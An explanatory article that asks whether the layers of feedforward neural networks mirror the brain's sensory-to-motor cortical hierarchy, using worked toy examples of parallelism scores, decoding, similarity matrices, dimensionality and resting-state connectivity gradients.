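# Does Depth in Feedforward Networks Mirror the Brain's Sensory-to-Motor Hierarchy?

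## What does it mean to say that network layers mirror a brain hierarchy?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple units that pass numbers to one another. In a feedforward network, the units are arranged in layers, and the numbers travel one way, from an input, through one or more hidden layers, to an output. The cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, also has something like an input and an output, since some of its areas receive signals from the eyes and ears and others drive the muscles. Most of the cortex lies in between. Several neuroscientists have reported that the two arrangements correspond, so that whatever changes from a network's first hidden layer to its last changes in the same order from sensory to motor cortex.

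In one of the two main reports, *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) compared brain scans of 96 people with a small network that had learned parts of the same rule-following task. In the other, *Multitask representations in the human cortex transform along a sensory-to-motor hierarchy*, Ito and Murray (2022) used scans of 24 people doing 26 tasks to train networks to turn the activity of a visual area into the activity of a motor area. How much these comparisons can show about the brain depends on what counts as a match and which order of brain areas one has in mind.

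### A network small enough to follow by hand

Suppose a device has two lights and two buttons. It should press the left button when exactly one light is on, and the right button otherwise. Two input units hold the state of the lights, x₁ and x₂, each of them 0 or 1. Each unit in the first hidden layer takes a weighted sum of the inputs and replaces it with zero if it is negative:

a₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)  a₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

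The second hidden layer does the same kind of sum on the results of the first, with a constant added in one unit:

b₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂)  b₂ = max(0, 1 − a₁ − a₂)

The output layer presses left if b₁ is larger and right if b₂ is larger. When only the left light is on, both hidden layers hold the pattern (1, 0). When only the right light is on, the first hidden layer holds (0, 1), but the second still holds (1, 0). So the first hidden layer shows which light is on, while the second shows only whether the lights differ.

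A layer's depth is its position in this sequence. The layer's representation of a condition, such as "left light on", is the pattern of values across its units in that condition. The weights in this example are simple enough to choose by hand, but in practice a training procedure adjusts them until the outputs are correct. Many networks also have connections that run backward or sideways. *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (Doerig, Sommers and colleagues, 2022) calls these networks recurrent and reserves "feedforward" for networks whose units receive input only from the layer below.

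Ito and colleagues' network works the same way on a larger scale. It has 28 input units, 12 for the task rules and 16 for the features of two successive stimuli. These are followed by hidden layers of 128 units each, then four output units, one for each finger that could press a button. The standard version has two hidden layers. For the comparison with the brain, the researchers added a third so that sensory, association and motor cortex would each have a corresponding layer.

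### What the scanner measures, and where

The brain data come from functional MRI, which measures the BOLD signal, the changes in blood flow and blood oxygen that follow nerve cell activity. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity*, a review of the method, describes this signal as an indirect measure that lags neural activity by a few seconds. Its link to oxygen use is also debated. *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (2025) reports places where the signal and oxygen use move in opposite directions, but others dispute this finding.

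The scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, 2 millimeters on a side in the scans Ito and colleagues used. A region's representation of a condition is the pattern of signal across its voxels. Voxels in the analysis therefore correspond to units in a network, although a voxel contains a very large number of neurons and a unit is a single number.

Both 2022 studies define brain regions using the atlas from *A multi-modal parcellation of human cerebral cortex* (Glasser, Coalson and colleagues, 2016), which divides the cortex into 360 parcels, 180 per hemisphere. Glasser and colleagues averaged scans of 210 healthy young adults and looked for places where the cortex changes sharply in thickness, myelin content (myelin is the fatty insulation of nerve fibers), response to tasks, or connections. In nearly all cases, they drew a border only where at least two of these measures changed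 together. They consider 180 per hemisphere a likely lower bound, because some parcels probably contain more than one area.

Ito and Murray sort the 360 parcels into three systems. The sensory system has 75 parcels, from the visual and auditory networks, and the motor system has 39, from the somatomotor network. The remaining 246, more than two thirds of the total, make up association cortex, which includes networks for attention, language and cognitive control, among others. These labels are rough, because association cortex groups together very different networks, and the somatomotor network includes areas for touch as well as movement, so part of the "motor" system receives signals from the body.

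### Where the idea came from

The habit of seeing cortex as a series of stages comes from research on vision. Following David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from single cells, neuroscientists ranked visual areas by the kind of information their cells respond to. In 1991 Daniel Felleman and David Van Essen published a wiring diagram that arranged the macaque's visual areas in levels, according to where in the thickness of the cortical sheet the connections between areas begin and end. Hundreds of thousands of arrangements satisfy that criterion equally well. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, point out that audiences often misread the diagram as a flowchart, with each area placed by its distance from the eye.

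Engineers adopted the layered picture. According to Doerig and colleagues, findings from visual neuroscience directly inspired convolutional networks, which detect the same features at every position in an image. In 2014 Daniel Yamins and colleagues, and separately Seyed-Mahdi Khaligh-Razavi and Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, reported that layers of networks trained to recognize objects could account for activity in higher visual cortex. Some of that resemblance is unsurprising, because visual neuroscience inspired the networks' design.

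Taylor, Hobbs and colleagues soon extended the comparison from vision to the whole cortex. In *The global landscape of cognition* (2015), they ranked 188 brain regions by how strongly each connects to the primary sensory areas, and called the result "network-depth". They then placed mental functions from about 17,000 imaging experiments along this ranking. Functions grew more abstract with distance from the senses, and the researchers likened this pattern to the way abstract features emerge in the deeper layers of artificial networks.

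### Order, content and computation

*Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, a philosophical paper, observes that neuroscientists use the same word, "hierarchy," to describe how areas connect, to classify areas by what they represent, and to explain how cognition works. People who compare networks with cortex switch between uses of the word in much the same way.

The weakest claim is only that some measured property rises or falls in the same order along the layers as along the cortex. The main comparison by Ito and colleagues is of this kind. They measured how abstractly each layer and each cortical system coded three sorts of rule, meaning how consistently it coded a rule whatever the other rules were. They cautiously "analogized" the layers to the three systems. To support such a claim, researchers need a measure that applies to both networks and brains, and an order of brain regions that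 they fixed before seeing the result. They also need enough stages, because three stages allow only six orders, so a random order would match the brain's one time in six.

Agreement in order does not determine what the stages contain, as a second solution to the two-light task shows. Its first hidden layer counts the lights instead of comparing them. One unit holds c₁ = x₁ + x₂ and the other holds c₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1). The second hidden layer can recover the same values as before, with b₁ = max(0, c₁ − 2c₂) and b₂ = max(0, 1 − c₁ + 2c₂).

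| Lights (left, right) | First hidden layer, comparing network | First hidden layer, counting network | Second hidden layer, both networks | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off, off | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | right |
| on, off | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | left |
| off, on | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | left |
| on, on | (0, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | right |

Both networks have the same number of distinct patterns at each layer: four at the input, three in the first hidden layer and two in the second. But the first hidden layer of the comparing network has the same pattern for "both off" and "both on", while that of the counting network has different patterns for those two and the same pattern whichever single light is on.

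A stronger claim is that each layer represents what its matched brain region represents. A layer's position in the sequence cannot establish this. In the visual example from *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, the early area V1 represents the wavelength of light and the later area V4 represents categories of color. A layer that matched V4 would have to produce similar patterns for different shades of red, and a layer could come later in the network without doing so.

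The evidence has to cover many conditions, each considered separately. Someone who tested the two small networks only with "both off" and "left on" would find their first hidden layers identical. Ito and Murray used 45 task conditions. They tabulated how similar the patterns were for every pair of conditions, in each of ten hidden layers and each of ten groups of 36 parcels running from the visual to the motor end. They then compared layer one with group one, layer two with group two, and so on. A convincing match also requires each layer to resemble its own group more than it resembles the others. This requirement is hard to meet because Ito and Murray found that association regions share much of their representational structure with other parts of cortex.

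The strongest claim is that the two systems carry out the same successive computations. Even a perfect match in content would not establish this. A third device could have two hidden stages that hold exactly the same patterns as those of the comparing network, but with a second stage that gets its input directly from the lights. Every comparison of patterns would succeed, even though the first stage contributed nothing to the answer. Finding this out would require disabling the first stage and checking whether the second goes wrong. Something similar may happen in cortex. Hilgetag and Goulas cite simulations which suggest that some visual signals reach V4 from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, without passing through the earlier visual areas.

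Timing would help too, if the measurements were fast enough. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* reports that in lateral prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, a representation of a stimulus's color appeared 63 milliseconds before a representation of the response. Functional MRI, with its lag of seconds, cannot resolve such a gap, and Ito and colleagues estimated a single pattern for each instruction period of almost four seconds. The prefrontal result also complicates the search for matching stages, because both steps took place in the same region.

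Doerig and colleagues also ask that a model of brain computation account for behavior and the dynamics of neural activity, and that it start from natural sensory input instead of features that people have labeled in advance. The network of Ito and colleagues has an input unit that represents "red", so its layers have no counterpart to whatever visual cortex does to get from light to "red". Neither of the 2022 studies disturbed a brain region or compared the timing of activity between regions, so their evidence concerns only order and, for Ito and Murray, content as well.

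### Low to high, or input to output?

All three claims presuppose an order of brain areas, but two different orders are called a hierarchy. One runs from low to high. *Functional connectivity development along the sensorimotor-association axis enhances the cortical hierarchy* describes it as an axis from "unimodal" cortex, which is tied to a single sense or to movement, up to "transmodal" association cortex, where different kinds of information come together. The other runs from input to output, starting with sensory cortex, passing through association cortex, and ending with motor cortex.

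The two orders differ in where they place motor cortex. Ito and Murray apply both to the same parcels. For the low-to-high order, they group 114 sensory and motor parcels and contrast them with 246 association parcels. For the sensory-to-motor order, they split the 114, placing 75 sensory parcels at the start and 39 motor parcels at the end. Both orders also appear in resting-state connectivity, the correlation in activity between brain regions while a person lies in a scanner without a task. In *Situating the default-mode network along a principal gradient of macroscale cortical organization*, Margulies, Ghosh and colleagues (2016) found that the main axis of variation runs from sensory and motor cortex to the default-mode network, a set of association regions involved in memory and daydreaming. Their second axis separates visual cortex from somatomotor and auditory cortex.

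There are good reasons to call primary motor cortex low in the hierarchy even though it comes last in the path from sensation to movement. *From Tones in Tinnitus to Sensed Social Interaction in Schizophrenia* describes a hierarchy within the motor system, with simple actions in primary motor cortex, more complex movements in the areas above it, and planning in prefrontal cortex. Kang, Trach and McDougle (2026), in *Abstract Representations of Sensorimotor Transformations in Human Premotor Cortex*, compared two levels of that hierarchy. Participants steered a cursor with wrist movements under two rules, one that rotated the cursor's path and one that mirrored it. Activity patterns in premotor cortex reflected both the direction of the movement and the rule being applied, while those in primary motor cortex reflected only the direction.

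A network that has learned to press buttons is in a similar position. In the two-light device, the second hidden layer retains only the choice of button. That layer is the deepest because it is next to the output, which doesn't imply that it should resemble the "highest" area of the brain. Treating the deepest layer as the highest does less harm in a network that names objects in photographs, because the output is a category and researchers compare the late layers with high-level visual areas, but it matters a good deal when the output is a movement. Hilgetag and Goulas note that a sequence of connections has a direction only once someone chooses a start and an end point. Taylor and colleagues chose only a start, the senses, so the deepest cortex on their ranking is whatever connects to the senses least. Ito and colleagues also chose an end, motor cortex. A network whose last hidden layer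 resembled motor cortex would support the input-to-output order and count against the low-to-high one.

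## How can abstraction be measured the same way in a layer and a brain region?

Comparing a layer with a sensory or motor region requires a measure that means the same thing in both. Individual units can't be matched to individual voxels. Every hidden layer in Ito and colleagues' network has the same number of units, while the number of voxels varies from parcel to parcel. The numbering of the units is also arbitrary, because reordering them together with their weights would not change the network's button presses. And because each voxel pools many neurons, even a network that copied the cortex neuron for neuron would have no unit that corresponds to a voxel.

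Neuroscientists get around this by comparing the relations among patterns. A pattern is a point in a space with one axis per unit or per voxel. The axes differ between the two systems, but in either one researchers can check whether two points are close together or whether two changes run in the same direction. *Representational maps in the brain* (Noda, Aschauer and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known case in which Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and coworkers showed people and monkeys the same images of animate and inanimate objects. They measured voxels in the human inferior temporal cortex, a late visual region, and single neurons in the monkey's. The objects fell into very similar groups in both species, and the comparison didn't require matching voxels to neurons.

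### Parallel changes

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced the parallelism score in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. It measures abstraction as how consistently a region or layer codes a variable as the other variables change. They defined it for variables with two values, and Ito and colleagues extended it to rules with four.

Each instruction in their task combined a logic rule (such as BOTH or EITHER), a sensory rule (such as RED or VERTICAL) and a motor rule, which named a finger. With BOTH and RED, for example, the participant had to judge whether both of two successive stimuli were red. Four rules of each sort make 64 combinations, or contexts.

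Suppose that a region has only two voxels, and leave the motor rule aside. The region's pattern is (2, 1) for BOTH with RED and (0, 1) for EITHER with RED. Switching the logic rule from BOTH to EITHER therefore changes the pattern by (−2, 0). With VERTICAL, the pattern for BOTH is (2, 3). If the pattern for EITHER is (1, 3), the same switch changes the pattern by (−1, 0). The cosine of the angle between two changes v and w is

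cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

which here comes to 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. The second change is half as long as the first, but the cosine depends only on direction. If the pattern for EITHER with VERTICAL is (2, 1) instead, the switch changes the pattern by (0, −2), at a right angle to the first change, and the cosine is 0. A cosine of −1 would mean that the sensory rule reverses the effect of the logic rule.

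In the full task, a switch from BOTH to EITHER can happen under 16 combinations of sensory and motor rule. That gives 16 changes and 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 comparisons between them, and the score is their mean:

PS = (1/120) Σ cos(vᵢ, vⱼ), summed over all pairs with i < j

Ito and colleagues print the formula with a division by 16. Taken literally, the formula would give parallel changes a score far above 1, but an average of cosines cannot exceed 1. Four logic rules form six pairs, so the researchers repeated the calculation for each pair and averaged the six results. They did the same for the sensory rules and the motor rules.

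Bernardi and colleagues had eight conditions, which a variable splits into two groups of four. To avoid assuming which conditions matched across the groups, they tried all 24 ways of pairing them and kept the highest average cosine. Picking the best of 24 gives a positive score even for random patterns, so the score means little unless it is compared with scores from the same procedure on shuffled data. Ito's group instead used the task design to fix the pairs, matching contexts that shared their other two rules. They also shuffled the rule labels 1,000 times to measure the scores expected by chance.

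### Decodable without being abstract

The more familiar way to look for a variable in brain activity is to decode it. A linear decoder compares a weighted sum of voxel activity with a threshold. In ordinary decoding, researchers fit the weights on some trials from every condition and test them on other trials from the same conditions. Cross-condition generalization is a harder test because they fit the decoder on some conditions and test it on others. Bernardi's group use the average result over all ways of dividing the conditions as their main definition of abstraction.

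The table shows how the measures can give different results for the two-voxel region. It varies only the pattern for EITHER with VERTICAL and keeps the other three patterns fixed.

| EITHER + VERTICAL | Cosine between the two changes | Can one linear decoder separate BOTH from EITHER in all four conditions? | Decoder fitted with RED, tested with VERTICAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 1 | yes | BOTH correct, EITHER on the threshold |
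| (2, 1) | 0 | no, same pattern as BOTH + RED | calls both patterns BOTH |
| (2, 5) | 0 | yes | calls both patterns BOTH |

In the last row, twice the first voxel minus the second voxel is positive for both BOTH patterns and negative for both EITHER patterns, so the logic rule is perfectly decodable. But a decoder trained only on the RED patterns would use the first voxel, with a threshold of 1. Both VERTICAL patterns have a 2 there, so the decoder would label each one BOTH and be right half the time, which is chance.

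The first row has the opposite problem. The changes are perfectly parallel, but the pattern for EITHER with VERTICAL falls on the threshold, so with a little noise the decoder gets it wrong half the time and its overall accuracy is 75%. Fitting with VERTICAL and testing with RED works better because the threshold is then 1.5 and both RED patterns fall on the correct side. Bernardi and colleagues warn that transfer can be poor despite parallel changes if the patterns in the test conditions lie much closer together than those in the training conditions.

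The gap between decoding and generalization also appears in neural recordings. Bernardi's group recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that saw one of four images and then had to release or keep holding a button. The correct response to each image depended on which of two contexts applied, and the context switched without warning every 50 to 70 trials. In the second or so after an image appeared, a decoder could read the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but its cross-condition generalization was at chance. Just before the image appeared, the same region had coded context abstractly. A region can evidently gain or lose abstract coding within a trial, and a functional MRI estimate spanning four seconds would blend the two states.

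Generalization for context was also lower on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, by about 0.11 in the hippocampus and 0.07 in each of the two prefrontal areas. The researchers contrast this with ordinary decoding, which did not differ significantly between correct and wrong trials. The contrast is weak because ordinary decoding fell nearly as much in the prefrontal areas, by 0.06 and 0.05, and these drops were not significant only because their uncertainty was larger.

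The same group found the gap in an artificial network with two hidden layers of 100 units. They trained it to say whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split eight digits into two groups of four. Decoders could read all of them from the second hidden layer, but only the two splits the network had learned passed the cross-condition test. The scans of Ito and colleagues are consistent with this result, since ordinary decoding picked out more regions than the parallelism score did.

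Scores below chance are also informative. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers fitted a decoder to tell from neural activity whether a person's own position in a chase game was on the left or right of the screen. The decoder scored 0.73 when they applied it to the position of the prey the person was chasing, and 0.32 for prey the person had passed over. Chance was about 0.5. A reliable 0.32 means the code for left and right had flipped, which is the decoding counterpart of a negative cosine.

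### Similarity tables

The parallelism score and cross-condition generalization each concern one variable at a time. A representational similarity matrix, the kind of table that Ito and Murray made, covers all conditions at once, with the similarity between two patterns in each cell. For the two-voxel region, with (1, 3) as the fourth pattern and the cosine between patterns as the measure of similarity, the table is:

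| | BOTH + RED | EITHER + RED | BOTH + VERTICAL | EITHER + VERTICAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOTH + RED | 1 | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| EITHER + RED | 0.45 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| BOTH + VERTICAL | 0.87 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.96 |
| EITHER + VERTICAL | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 1 |

Suppose a layer has three units, where the first responds like voxel 2, the second responds like voxel 1, and the third always outputs 0. Its four patterns are (1, 2, 0), (1, 0, 0), (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0), and its table is identical to the region's. To compare a layer with a region, researchers correlate the cells of one table with those of the other, leaving out the diagonal and counting each pair once. Four conditions give six cells to compare, while Ito and Murray's 45 conditions give 990.

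Many studies use the correlation between patterns, r, instead of the cosine, or tabulate 1 − r in a dissimilarity matrix, as Kriegeskorte's group did. The choice can matter a good deal. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites work in which the apparent agreement between networks depended on the similarity measure.

Two systems can even have the same table of cosines and differ completely in abstraction. Doubling the fourth pattern from (1, 3) to (2, 6) keeps its direction, so every cosine in the table stays the same. But the switch from BOTH to EITHER with VERTICAL now changes the pattern by (0, 3) instead of (−1, 0), and the parallelism score falls from 1 to 0. The score depends on the patterns' sizes, which cosines discard, so matching two cosine or correlation tables can't replace measuring abstraction directly. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear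 representations learned?*, avoid this problem by using a table of inner products, which keeps both size and direction and can be used to calculate the parallelism score.

### Few dimensions do not make a code abstract

Dimensionality is the number of independent directions over which the patterns for different conditions spread. To estimate it, researchers first calculate how much the patterns vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. These amounts are the eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the patterns' covariance matrix. The participation ratio condenses them into one number:

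PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

With four eigenvalues of 1, the ratio is 4² / 4 = 4. With eigenvalues of 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the total variance is the same but almost all of it lies along one direction, so the ratio is only 16 / 13.72, or about 1.17. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) describes the ratio as roughly the number of directions needed to account for 80% of the variance.

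A code can have a low participation ratio without being abstract. Abstraction does limit the number of dimensions a code can use. If the effects of the three rules in the 64-context task added up, each four-valued rule would contribute at most three directions, for a total of nine out of a possible 63. But in the two-light device from the previous section, the code loses dimensions as it becomes less abstract. At the input, turning on the left light has the same effect whether the right light is off or on, so the parallelism score for the left light is 1. The score is 0 in the first hidden layer of the comparing network and −1 in the second, where the right light reverses the left light's effect. Over the same three stages, the participation ratio falls from 2 to 1.8 to 1. The second hidden layer has the fewest dimensions but is the least abstract about the lights, because it retains only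 the choice of button.

A code can be abstract without being as low-dimensional as possible. Bernardi and colleagues point out that four activity patterns at the corners of a square represent two variables abstractly, and that moderately distorting the square adds a dimension while leaving generalization high. They found this kind of compromise in the monkeys. Context and reward were abstract in all three brain areas before the image appeared, but decoders could also distinguish the two groups for most of the other 33 ways of splitting the eight conditions.

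### When training makes a network abstract

Johnston and Fusi asked what would lead a feedforward network to code variables abstractly if it did not do so at the start. They took five continuous variables, which could stand for features of a berry such as color and shape, and scrambled them into the activity of 500 input units. The scrambled patterns had a participation ratio close to 200, and decoders fitted on one half of the variables' range did much worse on the other half. The researchers then trained a network on multiple yes-or-no tasks, each defined by a random straight cut through the five-dimensional space.

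After training on a single task, the patterns in the last hidden layer collapsed onto a line and were not abstract, much as in the two-light device. With eight tasks, decoders fitted on one half of the space were more than 90% correct on the other half. With nine, a linear regression recovered the actual values of the variables in that other half reasonably well (r² above 0.8), although the network had been trained only on yes-or-no answers. This happens because each task is a straight cut through a five-dimensional space, and the correct answers to many such cuts vary along only about five main directions. A five-dimensional code therefore serves all the tasks at once, and training strengthens it.

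The result depends on the training tasks. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and assigned yes or no to each cell at random, the answers to different tasks had little in common and the network did not become strongly abstract. But when the training also included 15 tasks that divided the space with a straight cut, the code remained strongly abstract even alongside more than 45 grid tasks. Which variables a network codes abstractly therefore depends on the tasks its designers chose.

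*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports a similar result in animals. Cells that distinguished two contexts with one set of colors did not at first distinguish them with another set. After learning, the cells' context preferences carried over from one set to the other (r = 0.37), and a decoder trained on one set also worked on the other.

Yang and colleagues have since worked out mathematically how the cosine develops during training, for two variables with two values each. They first treat linear networks, whose units only add up their inputs. If training continues long enough, the cosine in the last of L hidden layers settles at a value that depends on the cosine in the input, α_x, and the cosine in the target outputs, α_y:

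arctanh α = (1/(L + 1)) arctanh α_x + (L/(L + 1)) arctanh α_y

The function arctanh stretches the scale near 1 and −1. On this scale, the hidden layers lie at equal steps between the input and the last layer. For example, if the input has a cosine of 0, the targets have a cosine of 0.6, and there are three hidden layers, the formula gives 0.17, 0.33 and 0.48 for the first, second and third. Yang and colleagues trained small image-recognition networks on pictures of colored shapes and found the same rise with depth, although these networks break several of the theory's assumptions. In recordings from macaques, they also found that the inferior temporal cortex coded two properties of pictured objects, whether they were natural and whether they had limbs, more abstractly than the earlier area V4 did.

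Abstraction should therefore rise steadily from layer to layer whenever the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the network of Ito and colleagues, the rule inputs are already abstract. Each rule has its own input unit, so switching from BOTH to EITHER turns one unit off and another on, whatever the other rules are. Without noise, all three kinds of rule have a parallelism score of 1 at the input. The hidden layers do not have to discover the rules, so the question is which rules stay abstract at which depth.

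In nonlinear networks, the parallelism score also depends on whether one measures before or after the nonlinear step. Yang and colleagues prove that in very wide layers, ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero, either lowers a positive cosine or leaves it unchanged. To test a related prediction, they removed the nonlinear step from one stage of Gemma 4, a Google language model, and parallelism rose for all 18 translation pairs they tried, such as English to Spanish. Ito's group measured after ReLU and would probably have found higher scores just before it. With voxels, researchers cannot choose to measure before or after such a step.

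### Noise and voxel averaging

Networks give the same pattern every time for the same input, but brain scans are noisy, and Ito's participants did only two blocks of trials in each of the 64 contexts. This noise affects the four measures differently.

Measurement noise pulls the parallelism score toward zero. Suppose all 16 changes run in the same direction, but each estimate contains independent noise. With many voxels, the expected cosine between two estimated changes is about S / (S + N), where S is the squared length of the true change and N is that of the noise. If S and N are equal, a perfectly abstract region scores 0.5. If N is four times S, it scores 0.2. Low scores like those in the cortex may therefore reflect either a nearly parallel code measured with a lot of noise or a weakly parallel code measured with less. Independent noise alone is unlikely to produce a high score, because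 for any given pair of rules, each context contributes to at most one of the 16 changes.

Noise brings decoders closer to chance, and Yang and colleagues derive by how much. For a decoder fitted in one condition and tested in another, the error rate is approximately

error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

Here α is the cosine, ‖u‖ is the distance between the two average patterns in the test condition, σ is the spread of the noise along the decoder's axis, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a value. The formula assumes that the threshold moves to the midpoint of the test patterns, which avoids the problem in the first row of the table above. With a distance of 1 and noise of 0.5, a cosine of 1 gives an error rate of 16% and a cosine of 0.5 gives 31%. Doubling the noise while keeping the cosine at 1 also gives 31%, so generalization alone can't distinguish a less abstract region from a noisier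 one. Bernardi's group also notes that noise that is stronger in some directions than others can tilt the decoder away from the line between the average patterns, which the parallelism score does not measure.

Independent noise moves the correlations in a similarity matrix toward zero. It also usually raises the participation ratio, because it adds variance in every direction. For example, adding 1 to each of the eigenvalues 3.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 raises the ratio from 1.17 to about 2.5. A region with a weak signal and independent noise will therefore look less abstract and higher-dimensional than it is. Noise that all voxels share, such as the effect of a head movement, may instead lower the ratio by adding variance along a single direction.

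Voxel averaging is a separate problem that more scanning does not fix. If a voxel averages its neurons, changes that are parallel across the neurons remain parallel across the voxels unless they cancel out, but changes that are not parallel can appear parallel. For example, switching the logic rule might raise the activity of one neuron when the sensory rule is RED and of its neighbor when it is VERTICAL. These two changes are at right angles. If both neurons sit in the same voxel and the voxel's signal rises by the same amount each time, the cosine becomes 1. A decoder would then generalize across the two sensory rules, and the similarity matrix would show patterns that are more alike than those of the neurons. The participation ratio can also lose any dimension that exists only at a scale finer than a voxel. Johnston and Fusi correctly note that their measures of generalization do not depend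 on whether each neuron codes one variable or a weighted mixture of several. That holds when the mixing preserves the geometry of the patterns, but averaging thousands of neurons into one number generally does not preserve it.

Ito and colleagues added noise to the network's inputs when they calculated the parallelism score, to make the rules' input patterns less distinct. The noise lowered the scores, and the researchers chose how much to add, so the size of a layer's score cannot be compared with the size of a parcel's. They instead compared where each kind of rule scored highest. That comparison still assumes that differences in signal quality between cortical regions do not determine which region scores highest.

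## What order do resting-state connectivity gradients give the cortex?

Besides a measure that works in both systems, researchers need to decide which brain regions to compare with the first layer and which with the last. Ito and Murray ordered the regions by resting-state connectivity, which Margulies and colleagues had shown how to do. Margulies's method places two regions close together if their activity rises and falls in step with the same other parts of the brain, and it uses no information about what any region does.

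### From scans to axes

The calculation starts with each region's time series, a record of how its BOLD signal changes while a person lies in the scanner. Margulies and colleagues used an hour of recordings from each of 820 healthy adults and treated 91,282 points on the cortex and in deeper structures as separate regions, though the same steps work for 360 parcels. They correlated the time series of every pair of points and averaged the results across people. Each row of the averaged table is one point's connectivity profile, which lists how strongly that point correlates with every other point.

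They then kept the strongest 10% of entries in each row and set the rest to zero, along with the few negative correlations that remained. They compared the rows using cosine similarity. Two points score high if they correlate with the same places, even if they don't correlate strongly with each other.

The last step condenses this table of similarities into a few axes. One way to do this is principal component analysis, or PCA, which finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the perpendicular direction that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. Margulies and colleagues used a related method called diffusion embedding. To picture it, imagine a walker who jumps from point to point and lands more often on points with similar profiles. If Lᵢⱼ is the similarity of points i and j, and dᵢ is the sum of row i, the chance of jumping from i to j is

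Pᵢⱼ = Wᵢⱼ / Σₖ Wᵢₖ, where Wᵢⱼ = Lᵢⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ)

Dividing by √(dᵢdⱼ) reduces the influence of points that resemble many others. An axis is a set of values v, one per point, that satisfies Pv = λv. This means that replacing each point's value with the average value at the walker's next position multiplies every value by λ. When λ is close to 1, the axis separates groups of points that the walker rarely moves between. Gradient 1 is the axis with the largest λ, excluding the trivial solution in which every point has the same value. Gradient 2 has the next largest λ.

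### A cortex with six regions

Suppose a brain has two visual, two motor and two association regions. The regions in each pair correlate at 0.8. Visual regions correlate with motor regions at 0.3, and both correlate with association regions at 0.1. In an example this small, the correlations can serve directly as similarities, without thresholding them or comparing profiles.

Double-centering the table removes what all the regions have in common. It subtracts the row and column averages from each entry, then adds back the average of the whole table. For a visual and an association region, this gives 0.1 − 0.433 − 0.367 + 0.411 = −0.289. The centered table has two main axes, and the eigenvalue of each measures how much variation that axis captures.

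| | Visual | Association | Motor | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association axis | −0.29 | 0.58 | −0.29 | 1.73 |
| Visual–motor axis | −0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.20 |

Three more axes, with an eigenvalue of 0.2 each, only separate the two regions within a pair.

From left to right, the columns follow the path from sensory through association to motor cortex. Along this path, position on the association axis (gradient 1 here) rises and then returns to its starting value, while position on the visual–motor axis (gradient 2) changes in only one direction. A feedforward network that turns images into button presses also processes information in one direction, so its layers can follow gradient 2 from end to end but would have to reverse direction on gradient 1.

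Which axis comes first depends on the correlations. If visual and motor regions correlate at 0.1 and both correlate with association regions at 0.3, the same two axes appear, but the eigenvalue is now 1.07 for the association axis and 1.60 for the visual–motor axis. The two gradients have traded places. With r for the visual–motor correlation and s for the correlation of both with association regions, the eigenvalues are

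association axis: 1.8 + (2r − 8s)/3  visual–motor axis: 1.8 − 2r

The two eigenvalues are equal when r = s, so the association axis comes first only if visual and motor regions correlate more with each other than with association regions. If r and s are both 0.2, both eigenvalues are 1.4, and PCA could return any perpendicular pair of axes in the same plane, such as one that separates visual regions from everything else and another that separates motor from association regions.

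Diffusion embedding agrees with PCA on the original correlations that the association axis is gradient 1, with a λ of 0.75 compared with 0.46 for the visual–motor axis. A random walker in an association region has an 83% chance of being in an association region after the next jump. A walker in a visual region has a 23% chance of landing in a motor region and only an 8% chance of landing in an association region.

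### Gradient 1 in the human cortex

In resting-state data, gradient 1 runs from sensory and motor areas to the default-mode network, with regions for attention and cognitive control in between. Margulies and colleagues checked in several ways whether this axis runs from low-level to high-level processing. They divided it into 20 bins and used a large database of imaging studies to find the topics associated with activity in each bin. Topics such as "motor" and "visual perception" were associated with the low end, and "social cognition" and "autobiographical memory" with the high end. They also repeated the analysis on the wiring of 25 macaque cortical areas, mapped with injected tracers, and the main axis again ran from sensory and motor areas to association areas.

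Gradient 1 also follows the layout of the cortical sheet. Distance along the surface from the nearest of seven default-mode peaks accounts for 55% of the gradient's variance, and primary areas lie at least 40 millimeters from any of these peaks. Margulies and colleagues suggest that this distance shields the default-mode network from incoming signals and allows thought unrelated to what a person is seeing or hearing. But an axis would also track physical distance closely if neighboring points simply had similar signals.

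### A processing order or a contrast between the senses?

Gradient 2 separates visual cortex from somatomotor and auditory cortex. The position of auditory cortex counts against reading this axis as an order of processing. An order from input to output should put visual and auditory cortex near the start, because both receive sensory input. Instead, auditory cortex and the cortex for touch are at the same end as motor cortex. Ito and Murray count auditory parcels as sensory when they sort the cortex into three systems, but ordering the cortex by gradient 2 puts these parcels toward the motor end.

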